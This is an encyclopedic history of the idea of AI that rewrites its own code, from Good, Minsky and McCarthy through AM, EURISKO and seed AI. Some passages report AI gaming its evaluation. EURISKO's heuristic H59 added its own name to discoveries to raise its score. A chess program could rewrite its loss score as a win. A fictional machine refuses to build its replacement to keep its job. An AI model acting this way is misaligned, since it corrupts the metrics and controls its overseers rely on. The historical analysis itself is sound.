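# Seed AI, the Gödel machine and the idea of an AI that rewrites its own code

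## What it means for an AI to rewrite its own code

A self-rewriting AI is a computer program that changes the instructions producing its own behaviour. The idea is nearly as old as artificial intelligence research, and it usually described a machine that inspects its program, finds a better version and installs it, after which the new version does the same. In recursive self-improvement, the repeating form of this process, each gain must also make the system better at finding the next one. Yampolskiy (2015) calls this getting "better at getting better" in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*.

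Many early arguments about the danger of advanced AI relied on the idea of an AI that rewrites its own code, which had three main sources. Symbolic AI, which builds intelligence from explicit rules and symbols, supplied programs that other programs could read and edit. Around 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky began to write about "seed AI", an initial AI designed to understand and improve itself. LessWrong's *Seed AI* credits the term to him. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Stephen Omohundro's 2008 paper "The Basic AI Drives" then argued that almost any sufficiently advanced goal-seeking system would tend to improve itself.

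### Instructions, memory and weights

Programmers write source code, which is text in a programming language, with names for its parts and often comments that explain them. A processor cannot execute that text directly. In many languages, a program called a compiler first translates it into machine code, a sequence of numbers that stand for basic operations such as adding two values or copying a value from one place to another. The translation usually drops the names and comments. Someone who has only the machine code can follow every step and still struggle to work out what the program is for.

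Some of the first electronic computers took their instructions from plugboards and had to be rewired for each new program. John von Neumann's 1945 report on the EDVAC, a computer that John Mauchly and J. Presper Eckert were designing, described the alternative that became standard, the stored-program computer, which holds both its instructions and its data in memory as numbers. A program can therefore change its own instructions. For example, memory cell 100 might hold the number that means "add the contents of cell 200 to the running total". If the program adds 1 to that number, the processor will add the contents of cell 201 the next time it reaches cell 100. Early programmers used this trick to go through a list.

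Simply rewriting its own code is easy for a program and requires no intelligence. In *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy sorts such software into three levels. The lowest includes viruses that scramble their own code to evade detection software but keep the same underlying algorithm. The middle level consists of programs that tune themselves until they run out of gains. His example is a code optimiser applied to its own source code, which might gain 20 percent in efficiency on the first pass and 3 percent on the second, then reach a version it cannot improve after a few more. Only the top level is recursive self-improvement, and in 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working example. Extra hardware does not qualify by itself. A system would have to engineer a faster kind of memory, for example, rather than buy more of the kind it already has.

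Neural networks make it harder to say what a system's "own code" is. The program that runs a network is short and repetitive. It multiplies the inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, passes them through a simple function, and repeats. Training sets the weights through a very large number of small adjustments, and they account for nearly all the differences between networks with the same layout. Nobody writes the weights by hand, and they have no names or comments.

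Student, Daniel Bobrow's 1960s program for solving algebra problems stated in English, is legible, meaning that a reader, human or machine, can work out what its parts mean and use those meanings to predict the effect of a change. *Information* (1966), Scientific American's special issue on computing, printed part of the program's dictionary. One line records that "feet" is the plural of "foot", and anyone can tell roughly what would go wrong if that line were deleted. Knowing that a neural network weight has changed from 0.31 to 0.29 doesn't help a reader predict the effect in this way.

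### Good's explosion and Minsky's self-model

In the passage that later writers quote most, from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Good argued that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

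None of the steps in Good's argument requires a machine to look at its own program, since one machine designs another. Self-improvement comes up only once in the section where Good sets out the argument, in his reply to a science fiction story about a machine that refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good answered that such a machine could still improve its hardware, changing itself "out of all recognition, by acquiring new equipment".

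He also did not expect the workings of the first ultraintelligent machine to be easy to understand. He thought it would most likely contain a vast artificial neural network and would learn from positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. Its makers might not need a detailed theory of meaning, since the network would largely handle meaning itself. He also proposed a physical design for the network's weights. Neighbouring artificial neurons would communicate through tiny radio transmitters and receivers, the accuracy of the tuning would represent the strength of their connection, and reinforcement would improve the tuning.

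Good's earlier work was closer to the idea of a machine that rewrites itself. In a book review, Good (1951) guessed that a machine would probably pass from being a man's intellectual inferior to being his superior "if the machine could do its own programming". By *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), he had a sufficiently good machine design a better one, and he kept this version. Good (1962) noticed that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with something much better, a problem the science fiction story illustrates.

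The argument also needs a premise about the rate of improvement. If each machine were 10 percent better than its designer but took twice as long to produce, the sequence would progress very slowly. According to Yampolskiy, the philosopher David Chalmers supplies this premise in his version of the argument by assuming that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design the next generation. Whether that holds depends on how hard each further improvement is to find, which does not follow from Good's definition.

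Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, keeps to Good's wording and has each generation of machines create the next. Other retellings describe machines improving themselves, as when the journalist Deni Ellis Béchard writes of "Good's idea of rapid self-improvement". The slip is easy to make and may be partly harmless, since editing oneself and designing a successor can look much alike. Yampolskiy observes that when a system replaces most of its own source code, it is unclear what "self" refers to, and he suggests describing it as a system trying to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. The two tasks still differ because the designer of a new machine can start from scratch with a general theory of machines, while a self-editor starts with its existing program and needs to know what the parts do.

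Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, discussed programs that change themselves in an article on artificial intelligence in the September 1966 Scientific American. He wrote that programs of the day already learned in several ways, such as reusing methods that had solved earlier problems and adjusting some of their internal settings for the best performance, but none could make an important change to its own basic structure. Some early "self-organizing" programs had failed because they relied too heavily on random trial and error. A group at Carnegie had tried to make its General Problem Solver improve its own descriptive ability. Minsky thought this project was based on much sounder ideas, but the group left it unfinished when the programs involved could not communicate properly.

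Minsky thought a program would need at least a rudimentary understanding of its own problem-solving process, and some ability to recognise an improvement when it found one, to improve itself substantially. Given "a model of its own workings", it could apply its ordinary problem-solving power to improving itself. He saw no inherent reason why a machine could not do this, though existing programs could only improve programs much simpler than themselves.

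The passage is famous for its next remark, which predicts that a rapid evolutionary process will begin once people have built programs with a genuine capacity for self-improvement. "As the machine improves both itself and its model of itself", they will start to see everything they associate with consciousness, intuition and intelligence. The self-model matters because a program that changes itself without updating that model has a false description of its own workings, and it will plan its next change from that description. Later quotations have tended to separate the prediction from its conditions. Yampolskiy reproduces the prediction without the two requirements. Scientific American's own reprint, *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*, keeps the requirements but cuts the sentence about the model.

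### A chess program and three questions

Suppose a chess program has access to its own source code. One routine lists the legal moves, another scores positions, and a third searches possible continuations before choosing a move. The search routine examines every continuation four moves deep, two by each side. With about 30 legal moves at each turn, that comes to 30 × 30 × 30 × 30, or about 810,000 final positions. The program must decide whether to install a replacement search routine that skips any continuation that cannot affect the choice. In the best case, the replacement examines about 1,800 final positions and finds a move of the same value, and the time saved would let the program look nearly twice as far ahead.

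That depends on what counts as better, and a utility function is one way of fixing this. A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, which the agent tries to make as high as it can in expectation. For the chess program a win could count 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. To find the expected utility of an option, multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability under that option and add up the products:

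EU(option) = Σ P(outcome | option) × U(outcome)

Suppose the present search routine earns 0.50 points a game on average. The replacement would earn 0.56 if its code is sound, which has a probability of 0.8, and 0.30 if it contains a bug. Its expected utility is 0.8 × 0.56 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.508, slightly better than the present routine. But Good pointed out in 1965 that anyone who maximises expected utility also has to allow for the utility they expect to lose in handling information, including theorising. If studying the replacement uses up computing time worth 0.01 points a game, the expected utility of studying and installing it drops to 0.498, and the program would do better to keep its present code.

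Even after a successful replacement, the program would play better chess but be no better at writing programs, so this would not be recursive self-improvement. The improvement would be recursive only if the same search routine also looked for rewrites, which is roughly what Minsky had in mind when he imagined a machine applying its problem-solving power to itself.

Designs for self-rewriting systems differ mainly in what the system reads, what must be true before it can make a change, and what must stay fixed.

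The system could read its source code, machine code, weights, a separate self-model or just a record of its past results. If the chess program can read its source code, it can locate its search routine and see which other parts rely on it. If a neural network chooses the moves, there may be no separate routine to locate. Minsky proposed a self-model. Good's argument doesn't specify what the system reads, because a machine can design other machines without reading itself.

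A change to the program can be justified by a proof or a test. The replacement routine above can be justified by proof, because a mathematician can show that the continuations it skips never alter the result. Another routine might discard every move that looks weak. It would be faster still, but it would sometimes miss a queen sacrifice that wins the game, so no proof will show that it always finds as good a move. The program would have to test it, for example by playing 1,000 games against the old version. A score of 540 points would be at least two and a half standard errors above an even result, so luck would be an unlikely explanation, but it would be weak evidence of how the new version would do against opponents with a different style. A program can also do well in a test for the wrong reason. Good pointed out that a machine might beat a grandmaster using only a stored opening trap,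 and he proposed shuffling the pieces on the back rank before each game so that memorised openings would be useless.

Yampolskiy divides the approaches to recursive self-improvement in much the same way. One approach searches all possible programs up to some size for a provable improvement. In theory it will find a better program if one exists, but in practice the search would take far too long. The other approach assumes a system good enough at science to engineer and test its own replacement. He regards the fundamental open problem as whether any system can intentionally invent something more capable than itself.

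The scoring rule is the clearest example of what must stay fixed. If the chess program can rewrite every part of itself, it can change the line that scores a loss as 0. If it changes that score to 1, every loss is recorded as a success. The program would approve this edit if it used the new rule to judge it, but not if it used the old one, so the designer has to decide which rule applies. Yampolskiy writes that the encoded goals and the module that verifies changes might have to stay the same from one version to the next, and he compares them to stretches of DNA that related species share almost unaltered. The early texts are less specific. Good wrote in 1959 that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings", but he described no mechanism for keeping that aim in place, and Minsky left open whether people could retain control at all.

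### Timeline, 1956–2008

- **1956:** The Dartmouth summer conference, the founding meeting of AI research, took place. Its organisers had proposed self-improvement as one of the subjects for study.
- **1958:** John McCarthy began work on Lisp, a language in which programs have the same form as the data they handle.
- **1959:** Good described an "explosion" that would begin once a machine could design a better machine.
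- **1965:** Good published the ultraintelligent-machine argument.
- **1966:** Minsky published his remark about a machine that improves itself and its model of itself.
- **Early 1980s:** Douglas Lenat developed EURISKO, a program that could modify its own rules of thumb.
- **1987:** Schmidhuber's diploma thesis applied genetic programming, which breeds programs by variation and selection, to the improvement of genetic programming itself.
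- **About 2000:** Yudkowsky began publishing on seed AI.
- **2003:** Schmidhuber introduced the Gödel machine.
- **2007:** Omohundro spoke on the nature of self-improving AI at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco.
- **2008:** Omohundro published "The Basic AI Drives".

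## Symbolic AI and programs that machines could read and edit

Minsky required a self-improving program to have a model of its own workings. This requirement is much easier to meet when the program consists of statements whose meanings somebody knows, as symbolic AI programs did. Some founders of symbolic AI also thought that any intelligent program would have to consist of such statements. If they were right, any intelligent program would be legible, even if its programmers hadn't designed it that way for their own convenience.

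### The advice taker

The best early case for this view comes from McCarthy (1960), in *Programs with Common Sense*, presented at a conference in Teddington, England, in November 1958. McCarthy wanted programs that learn from experience as effectively as people do. In principle, a machine could learn any behaviour by trying out variations. He wrote that it might represent behaviours as neural networks, Turing machines (idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape) or ordinary computer programs, but he saw two problems with all three: interesting behaviours are extremely rare among the possible ones, and small, interesting changes in behaviour don't correspond to simple changes in the network or program. He compared this to an animal whose genes were a set of blueprints. A random change to a blueprint would usually produce a wart, parts that do not meet, or a drawing from which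 nobody could build an animal.

McCarthy's example of an interesting change was discovering "the opposition", a checkers principle about who gains from having to move when opposing pieces face each other. A teacher can explain it in a few sentences, and the pupil will then play better in many positions. In a neural network, learning it might alter a large number of weights, and nobody could predict which ones. McCarthy knew of no way to express such abstractions except in language, so he proposed a program that reasons in sentences. He argued that a program can learn only what people could also tell it.

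The argument is even stronger for a program that improves itself. It has to search for better versions of itself, and the search is hopeless unless worthwhile changes are short in its notation. McCarthy listed five features that a machine would need to evolve human-level intelligence. One was that everything except its most routine behaviour should be improvable, including "the improving mechanism". His own work concentrated on another, that interesting changes should be simple to express.

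He called the proposed program the advice taker. Earlier programs that handled formal logic, such as the Logic Theory Machine of Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, kept their heuristics (rules of thumb for choosing what to try next) in ordinary program code. The advice taker would hold its heuristics as sentences in the same logical language as its facts. A person could then improve its behaviour by telling it something, even if they knew little or nothing about how it worked inside.

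In McCarthy's worked example, a man sitting at his desk at home wants to get to the airport. The program's memory contains sentences such as these:

```
at(I, desk)
at(desk, home)
at(car, home)
walkable(home)
drivable(county)
want(at(I, airport))
```

Other sentences place the home and the airport in the county, state the conditions for walking and driving, and make "at" transitive, so that if x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z. The program deduces that the man can walk to the car and then drive from there to the airport. Its last deduction is a command, do(go(desk, car, walking)), which it carries out. Anyone who deletes the sentence drivable(county) can predict that the program will stop planning to drive, and another program with the same rules could predict this too. The advice taker's formulas could also stand for programs, so it might have reasoned about procedures in the same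 way as about cars. One short list of "standing orders" would change only in major revisions.

In the discussion printed with the paper, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel said that it belonged in the Journal of Half-Baked Ideas, which I. J. Good had recently proposed. He pointed out that if a man can be "at" a desk and the desk "at" home, then "at" must mean something like "part of" or "right next to". But being right next to something is not transitive. If it were, a chain of neighbouring objects would put everything next to everything else.

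Bar-Hillel had found a sentence that was easy to read but false. If a programmer replaced every "at" with "R7", the program would make exactly the same deductions, though people would find its premises harder to read. A familiar word helps a reader see what the programmer meant, but what the program does with it depends on every rule that mentions it. A reader can check all of sixteen premises, but someone could understand each of a hundred thousand separately and still be unable to predict what adding one more would do.

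McCarthy described the advice taker before he had started programming it. It influenced a good deal of work on planning and knowledge representation, but according to Hall's *Self-improving AI* (2007), it never showed the general learning ability that was its purpose.

### Programs in the form of lists

The advice taker needed a programming language that could handle sentences as easily as numbers. In an MIT progress report, McCarthy and Minsky described Lisp, a language for "manipulating symbolic expressions" that they would use to program the advice taker and that would also have more general uses.

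Nearly everything in Lisp is a list, written as items between parentheses, and an item can itself be a list. For example, (PLUS 2 3) is both a list of three items and an instruction to add 2 and 3. Lisp has functions that take the first item from a list or join two lists. Because a Lisp program is a list, the same functions work on programs.

This two-line function simplifies one that Lenat gives in *EURISKO* (1983):

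```
(LAMBDA (s) (AND (IS-SET s)
                 (EVERY s IS-SET)))
```

LAMBDA (s) announces a function with one input, called s. The function answers "true" if s is a set and every member of s is a set too, so it defines the concept "set of sets". Suppose the program has stored this list under the name DEFINITION. Another function can now edit it:

```
(SUBST 'IS-LIST 'IS-SET DEFINITION)
```

SUBST goes through the list, including the lists inside it, and returns a copy with IS-LIST wherever IS-SET stood:

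```
(LAMBDA (s) (AND (IS-LIST s)
                 (EVERY s IS-LIST)))
```

The result defines "list of lists", and the program can run it at once. A machine-code program can also edit itself, as in the example of the memory cell that adds a different number each time. Lisp's advantage is that the parentheses show where each condition starts and ends, so an edit can swap one complete condition for another. But SUBST has no information about sets or lists, and would replace IS-SET with BANANA in the same way. A program needs information beyond the function's text to determine that the new definition is more general than the old one and worth having.

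### Two hypotheses about symbols

In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, published in 1976, Newell and Simon turned the working practice of symbolic AI into a general claim. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that holds expressions made of symbols and has processes for creating, changing, copying and destroying them. These expressions can stand for things in the world or for processes that the machine can carry out, so the system can change its own programs. The physical symbol system hypothesis states that such a system has everything general intelligence requires, and that anything with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be such a system.

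The hypothesis does not quite imply that an intelligent program will be legible, because its symbols must stand for something but an outsider might be unable to tell what. Brian Cantwell Smith's 1982 doctoral thesis at MIT came closer with the knowledge representation hypothesis. It holds that any intelligent mechanical process will contain ingredients that outside observers naturally read as statements of what the process knows, and that these same ingredients will cause the behaviour that shows the knowledge. A comment in a program's source code meets only the first condition, because the computer ignores it. A weight in a neural network helps to cause the behaviour, but nobody can read it as a statement. If Smith's hypothesis were true, a machine could change its own behaviour by finding the statement responsible and editing it. His thesis also described a version of Lisp in which a running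 program can inspect and alter the process that interprets it.

Neither hypothesis covered all the AI research of its day. Only the symbolic tradition assumed that a machine's knowledge would be legible, and other machines had been learning numbers from the start. McCarthy's paper mentions Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which improved the weights it gave to different factors when scoring a position. A simple scoring rule might be 4 × (my pieces − your pieces) + 1 × (my available moves − your available moves), and after more games the program might change the 4 to a 5. Samuel had chosen the factors, so a reader could still tell what each weight was for, but the weight's value came from play and no one had stated it. Frank Rosenblatt spoke at the same Teddington conference about the perceptron, a network whose learned connections had no such labels. McCarthy knew about neural networks and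 gave his reasons for preferring sentences.

### AM: new concepts from edited definitions

Douglas Lenat's program AM, completed in 1976, edited Lisp code to search for new mathematical concepts, starting from elementary ideas about finite sets. It stored each concept as a record with named slots for its examples, its generalisations and so on. The definition slot held a Lisp function that tested whether something was an example of the concept, like the set-of-sets function above. AM used 243 heuristics to choose promising tasks and rate how interesting the results were.

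If a heuristic proposed generalising "set of sets", AM could substitute "list" for "set" in the definition. It would then treat the new function as the definition of a similar but more general concept. It created a record for the concept, and later it might look for examples and conjecture patterns among them. AM edited a function without first working out what the new version would mean, then ran it to find out.

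A surprisingly large share of these edits produced useful concepts, and AM moved from sets to arithmetic. Lenat later warned against reading much into that move, because AM started with the concept of a bag, a collection that can contain the same item more than once. Bags are the natural way to represent the inputs to arithmetic. For example, 4 can be factored into 2 and 2, which a set would reduce to a single 2.

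Haase (1987) recalled in *Discovery Systems* that AM, using amazingly simple methods, had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines "to our doorstep", but no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed. AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and fewer and fewer of its edits produced anything useful. Its heuristics suited its initial concepts, but it could not discover new heuristics for the fields it had opened up. AM rewrote its mathematical definitions without changing how it searched for them.

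### EURISKO: heuristics applied to heuristics

The obvious remedy was to treat heuristics as another field to explore. In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat observed that a program can record and inspect how it runs, so it can experiment on heuristics as well as on numbers. EURISKO, the successor to AM, represented each heuristic as a concept with slots and had no separate kind of rule for changing rules. A heuristic for generalising any operator with a long record of success could also apply to other heuristics, since heuristics are operators too.

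In the first attempts, each heuristic had an IF slot for its conditions and a THEN slot for its actions, and some of these slots held more than a page of Lisp. Edits to such large blocks of code nearly always produced rubbish. Over about six years, Lenat and his colleagues split the blocks into smaller slots. For example, they noticed that many heuristics printed a message just before finishing, so they created a slot called ThenFinallyPrint and moved the printing instructions there. The average code in a slot shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the same editing operations began to produce useful heuristics. EURISKO eventually began to define new kinds of slot itself, about one for every seven heuristics it found.

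In one example of this recursion, a heuristic called H12 had a good record, so another heuristic proposed generalising it. A third replaced the AND joining the conditions in H12's test for possible relevance with OR. The new version passed its relevance test much more often than H12 but was useful no more often. EURISKO deleted it and then wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. Most were too sweeping, so EURISKO followed each only some of the time and recorded how well it did. One surviving rule was never to replace AND with OR in the conditions of a heuristic. This rule changed how the program looked for changes, as recursive self-improvement requires, though the change was very small.

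In mathematics, EURISKO ran for about 500 hours and considered another thousand concepts. It found 200 of them interesting, including 11 valuable new heuristics and 7 useful kinds of slot. None of the new heuristics was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory.

EURISKO also edited parts of its own code. Lenat had given it descriptions of 200 common Lisp functions and about half of its own functions. The Lisp functions included EQUAL, which tests whether two structures have the same contents, and EQ, a faster and stricter test of whether they are the same object in memory. EURISKO conjectured, correctly, that EQ was a special case of EQUAL, and began replacing EQUAL with EQ in its own code to save time. Occasionally a replacement improved the code, but most introduced bugs, because two lists with the same contents can be stored in different places in memory.

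EURISKO could also read its control code, which chose topics, tasks and heuristics. Lenat had represented this code explicitly so that the program could improve it, but he reports that its attempts "always resulted in bugs". He blamed the program's poor knowledge of programming and of how learning works. It had full access to the code but too little information about what the code did to predict the effect of a change.

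### The fleet tournaments

EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of futuristic ships. The rules fill more than a hundred pages. Each ship has about 50 parameters with roughly 10 possible values each, so there are on the order of 10⁵⁰ designs for a single ship. Lenat entered a conventional fleet of twenty large ships and 146 concepts that described the game. EURISKO varied the fleet, simulated battles between the versions, and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules that guided the next variations. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, a journalist's account, describes the process as natural selection.

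Lenat took a fleet of 96 ships to the 1981 national tournament, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most opponents brought about 20 large, fast ships with one enormous gun each. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire destroyed 15 of EURISKO's ships and 5 of the opponent's. After four exchanges, EURISKO had 46 ships left and the opponent had 1. EURISKO's fleet won the tournament, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and a new fleet of fast, unarmoured ships won again.

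EURISKO won mostly by finding loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of 10, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat went through the results every morning, deleting heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit and the program 40%, and said that neither could have won alone.

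In these runs EURISKO rewrote fleets and rules for designing fleets. Some of the rules carried over to the following year, such as one that recommended nearly extreme solutions, so it got somewhat better at designing fleets. It did not successfully improve the control code that ran the search. The victories are weak evidence about a program's ability to redesign itself, though they are good evidence that a program can exploit a rule book that people have barely explored.

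A less famous result is more relevant to self-rewriting. EURISKO gave every heuristic a worth from 0 to 1,000, which rose when the heuristic contributed to valuable discoveries. H59, one of the first heuristics that EURISKO wrote, soon reached 999. Lenat and his colleagues could not at first see why. They watched it run and found that whenever a new conjecture received a high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

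Preventing this kind of cheating was hard because the heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code and could change any safeguard written into it. The team finally set aside a small body of code that the rest of the system could not modify. Another heuristic was the rule that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and that EURISKO should delete them. It was machine-made itself, and by chance it was among the first that EURISKO deleted.

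### Why the edits worked when they did

Lenat and Brown (1984), in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, traced the programs' successes and failures to the relationship between form and content. Random or nearly random edits worked when a small change in the text of a definition made a small, meaningful change in what it defined. John McCarthy had built Lisp on mathematical foundations, so many useful mathematical concepts have very short definitions in it. Lenat concluded that AM had been exploring short Lisp functions, a large share of which happened to be interesting mathematics, and wrote that this made its success look much more like a fluke.

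Length matters because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with it. With a vocabulary of 20 symbols, there are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, sequences of five symbols, and a fast program can try a good fraction of them. There are about 10²⁶ sequences of twenty symbols. A program that can't interpret its edits will therefore find useful five-symbol definitions fairly often, but almost never a useful twenty-symbol one.

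Lisp has no such natural fit with heuristics, which took a page or more to write. EURISKO's slots tried to create one by keeping each piece of code short and letting the program identify what it was for. For example, any entry in the slot for defining new concepts had a known purpose, a standard format and a predictable running time. Lenat found that EURISKO succeeded in automatic programming only when it edited functions he had divided up in this way.

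The explanation fits the two programs well, but it was also derived from them. Lenat admitted that using his conclusions to explain AM and EURISKO was circular, and that only work in new domains could test those conclusions. Other researchers doubted how much anyone had learned from AM. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM to illustrate a general problem: AI researchers built large, impressive-looking programs without always stating their theoretical content clearly. They found some of AM's techniques obscure despite its performance. Lenat and Brown's paper immediately followed theirs in the same issue of *Artificial Intelligence*.

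Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a success because it had behaved in new and interesting ways, but a methodological failure because no follow-up studies had established why. Haase was kinder, writing that AI researchers usually drop a project after a few examples and brief fame, and that Lenat's attempt to explain AM's problems was somewhat novel. The dispute gives reason to doubt that a machine will understand a program because it can read it. AM was written in Lisp, the language best suited to the purpose, and its author still took about seven years to reach this explanation of why it worked.

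Minsky and McCarthy had imagined that legible code would let a program model its own workings and predict the effect of an edit before making it. AM and EURISKO instead mostly guessed at edits and tested them, in a notation that gave guesses a good chance of working. Yudkowsky, who later discussed EURISKO in his writing on seed AI, wanted a program that could predict the effects of its edits.

### The bootstrap fallacy

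By the time Hall reviewed the subject in 2007, many researchers in AI and cognitive science thought the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit was a mistake, which they called the bootstrap fallacy. Their evidence was half a century of learning programs that stopped improving at a disappointingly low level. Yampolskiy reports that critics still cited this fallacy in 2015 to explain why nobody had achieved sustained recursive self-improvement.

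Hall thought the charge was true of many programs. Those that learned from experience could not learn outside an area fixed in advance, and the more general ones "learned" only when somebody programmed them. He found it ironic that critics usually cited AM and EURISKO, since these had come closest to the kind of learning people wanted. Automatic programming, the attempt to have programs write programs, had been a strong subfield until about 1980 and had since largely disappeared, though Omohundro was among those still interested. Genetic programming survived, but it hit the same limit as AM on the complexity of what it could produce.

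The charge, however, is that no machine could do better than the ones in these cases. Hall set out two more arguments for it. The first is that chimpanzees learn a great deal but will never build a machine as intelligent as a chimpanzee, and humans do not get exponentially smarter either, so no known intelligence has the ability in question. The second is that every learning system needs some bias towards particular kinds of answer. A stronger bias makes learning faster but narrows what the system can learn, so any system fast enough to be useful will have limits.

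Hall replied that the scientific community already does what the critics call impossible, an argument he considered the most convincing on either side. Individual scientists have limited memories, get stuck in their assumptions and die, but the community has no apparent limit on what it can learn, because some members start with different biases and eventually one of them is right. If people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of such machines that could go on improving. Hall added that the machines would first have to reach the level of research scientists, so any takeoff would be slower than some writers feared.

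Hall's argument answers the claim that unlimited self-improvement is impossible, provided that science has no limit, which nobody can observe directly. It doesn't apply to a program at the level of EURISKO, because it assumes a human-level machine. Early researchers had hoped to reach that level by self-improvement, but in Hall's argument the bootstrapping would begin only after people had solved the hardest part by other means.

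Hall's argument from evolution is more useful to someone building such a program. Evolution also searches by making changes and testing them, and each addition to an organism enlarges the space it has to search. By the reasoning that applies to AM, evolution should have stalled at single-celled life. It did not, so some technique must keep the search manageable as complexity grows. Hall quotes McCarthy's remark from half a century earlier that it is very hard to see how small genetic changes produce so many interesting changes in an animal. Lenat and his colleagues tried to give a program the same advantage through EURISKO's slots, many of which they had to work out by hand.

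## Seed AI: self-improvement through self-understanding

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a theoretical chapter not printed until 2007, Yudkowsky (2002) complained that AI researchers had written EURISKO off as a failed hypothesis when they could have reused its self-modifying heuristics. In his own proposal, however, an AI would understand its code before editing it. He developed this proposal in documents written between 1998 and 2008, most of them for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

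### The term and its meaning

Yudkowsky (1998) announced the first version of "Coding a Transhuman AI" on a mailing list in September. It was about half finished, and one of its first sections was titled "Seed AIs". Yudkowsky (1999) claimed to have coined the term and defined a seed AI as one "that understands its own source code" and can rewrite it. Another subscriber asked what it would mean for a program to understand anything. Yudkowsky referred him to a section of the draft on representing, noticing, understanding and inventing, and much of his later writing on seed AI addresses the same question at greater length.

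Version 2.0 came out in May 2000, when Yudkowsky (2000) told the list that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived". *General Intelligence and Seed AI* followed in 2001 and provided the background theory for *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length work on goals. By 2002 the definition of a seed AI had become an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement".

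Good's argument started from an ultraintelligent machine, while Yudkowsky's started from a much less capable one, "a mind built in its own presence". Engineers would first assemble crude subsystems into a complete but feeble mind, then use whatever intelligence it had to help build the rest. Self-improvement could therefore start long before the AI reached human level. A seed AI would also change its own program instead of designing a separate machine, so its engineers would give it, from the outset, the means to understand that program.

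Some later definitions of seed AI leave out understanding. LessWrong's entry describes an AI that recursively rewrites its source code without human intervention, probably starting with minimal intelligence and evolving to human level over many iterations. Yudkowsky had already rejected almost exactly this idea. He wrote that seed AI was not a way around the problem of general intelligence "by bootstrapping from an unintelligent core", and that it would bring benefits only once there was some intelligence to use. He expected human programmers to do nearly all the work for a long time.

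### A sense for code

People have to reason about code because they cannot see it the way they see a table. Yudkowsky (2000), in *What is a codic cortex?*, gives the example of someone reading a program that plays tic-tac-toe. The reader works out what each line does and builds an argument that the lines together play the game. In all but very small programs, the reader loses track and ends up thinking about what the code is supposed to do instead of the code itself. By contrast, people don't have to infer the edge of a table from patches of light and dark, because the visual cortex detects it for them. Yudkowsky wanted an equivalent for code, a sensory modality he called a codic cortex.

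Yudkowsky was inspired by David Marr's model of vision, in which the brain extracts increasingly complex features in stages between the flat image and the solid object. Marr called the intermediate stage "2½-D", and Yudkowsky wrote on the mailing list that AI needed "2.5D code". A low-level feature of code might be that an instruction uses a memory address without first checking that it points anywhere. Qualities such as modularity would be near the highest level. The modality might extract such features by running each line on a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones, and forming a statistical picture of its behaviour.

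One of the test cases in *Levels of Organization* is the Fibonacci sequence (0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8…), where each number is the sum of the two before it. Here are two ways to compute its nth number, in the programming language Python:

```
def fib_a(n):
    if n < 2:
        return n
    return fib_a(n - 1) + fib_a(n - 2)

def fib_b(n):
    a, b = 0, 1
    for i in range(n):
        a, b = b, a + b
    return a
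```

The first function calls itself to get the two previous numbers, and the second builds up to the answer by adding from the start of the sequence. They look different but always give the same answer. Yudkowsky asked which features the modality would have to extract for an AI to perceive them as the same code. An AI that could do this might replace `fib_a` with `fib_b`, which would save a lot of computation. To find the 30th number, `fib_a` makes about 2.7 million calls, while `fib_b` runs its loop 30 times.

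Hal Finney, another subscriber to the list, doubted that a coding cortex could do more than local parsing and improvement, which existing software already did. He thought anything further would take a deep understanding of what the code was for. Fabulich (2000) replied that a fragment of a brain could do part of the work, but would need the rest of the brain to give it something to do. Yudkowsky similarly thought that the modality would perceive code without writing it, and could do nothing outside a larger mind. In a post a month later, Yudkowsky (2000) gave the order of construction for an AI that could redesign its source code: program the modality so that the AI can perceive a single function, train concepts on what it perceives, then teach it to think with those concepts.

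He compared human programmers to blind painters who put down one pixel at a time. He thought an AI with a sense for code might overtake them at programming before it matched their general intelligence. This was an argument about design, with no prototype to support it. It also didn't answer Finney's point, because an AI could perceive that two functions do the same thing without knowing why the program needs either of them.

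### Knowing what the parts are for

That knowledge would have to come from the AI's model of itself. Yudkowsky explained self-modelling with an imaginary AI named Aisa. First, Aisa registers when it uses a rule of thumb. Then it notices that it tends to use a certain rule in certain situations, with certain results, so it can predict its own behaviour. Finally, it acts on the prediction, for example by giving more computing time to a process that has produced useful ideas in similar situations. Yudkowsky thought that Aisa could then legitimately speak of "Aisa", unlike a program that has a data structure labelled with its own name but no such connection between that structure and its behaviour.

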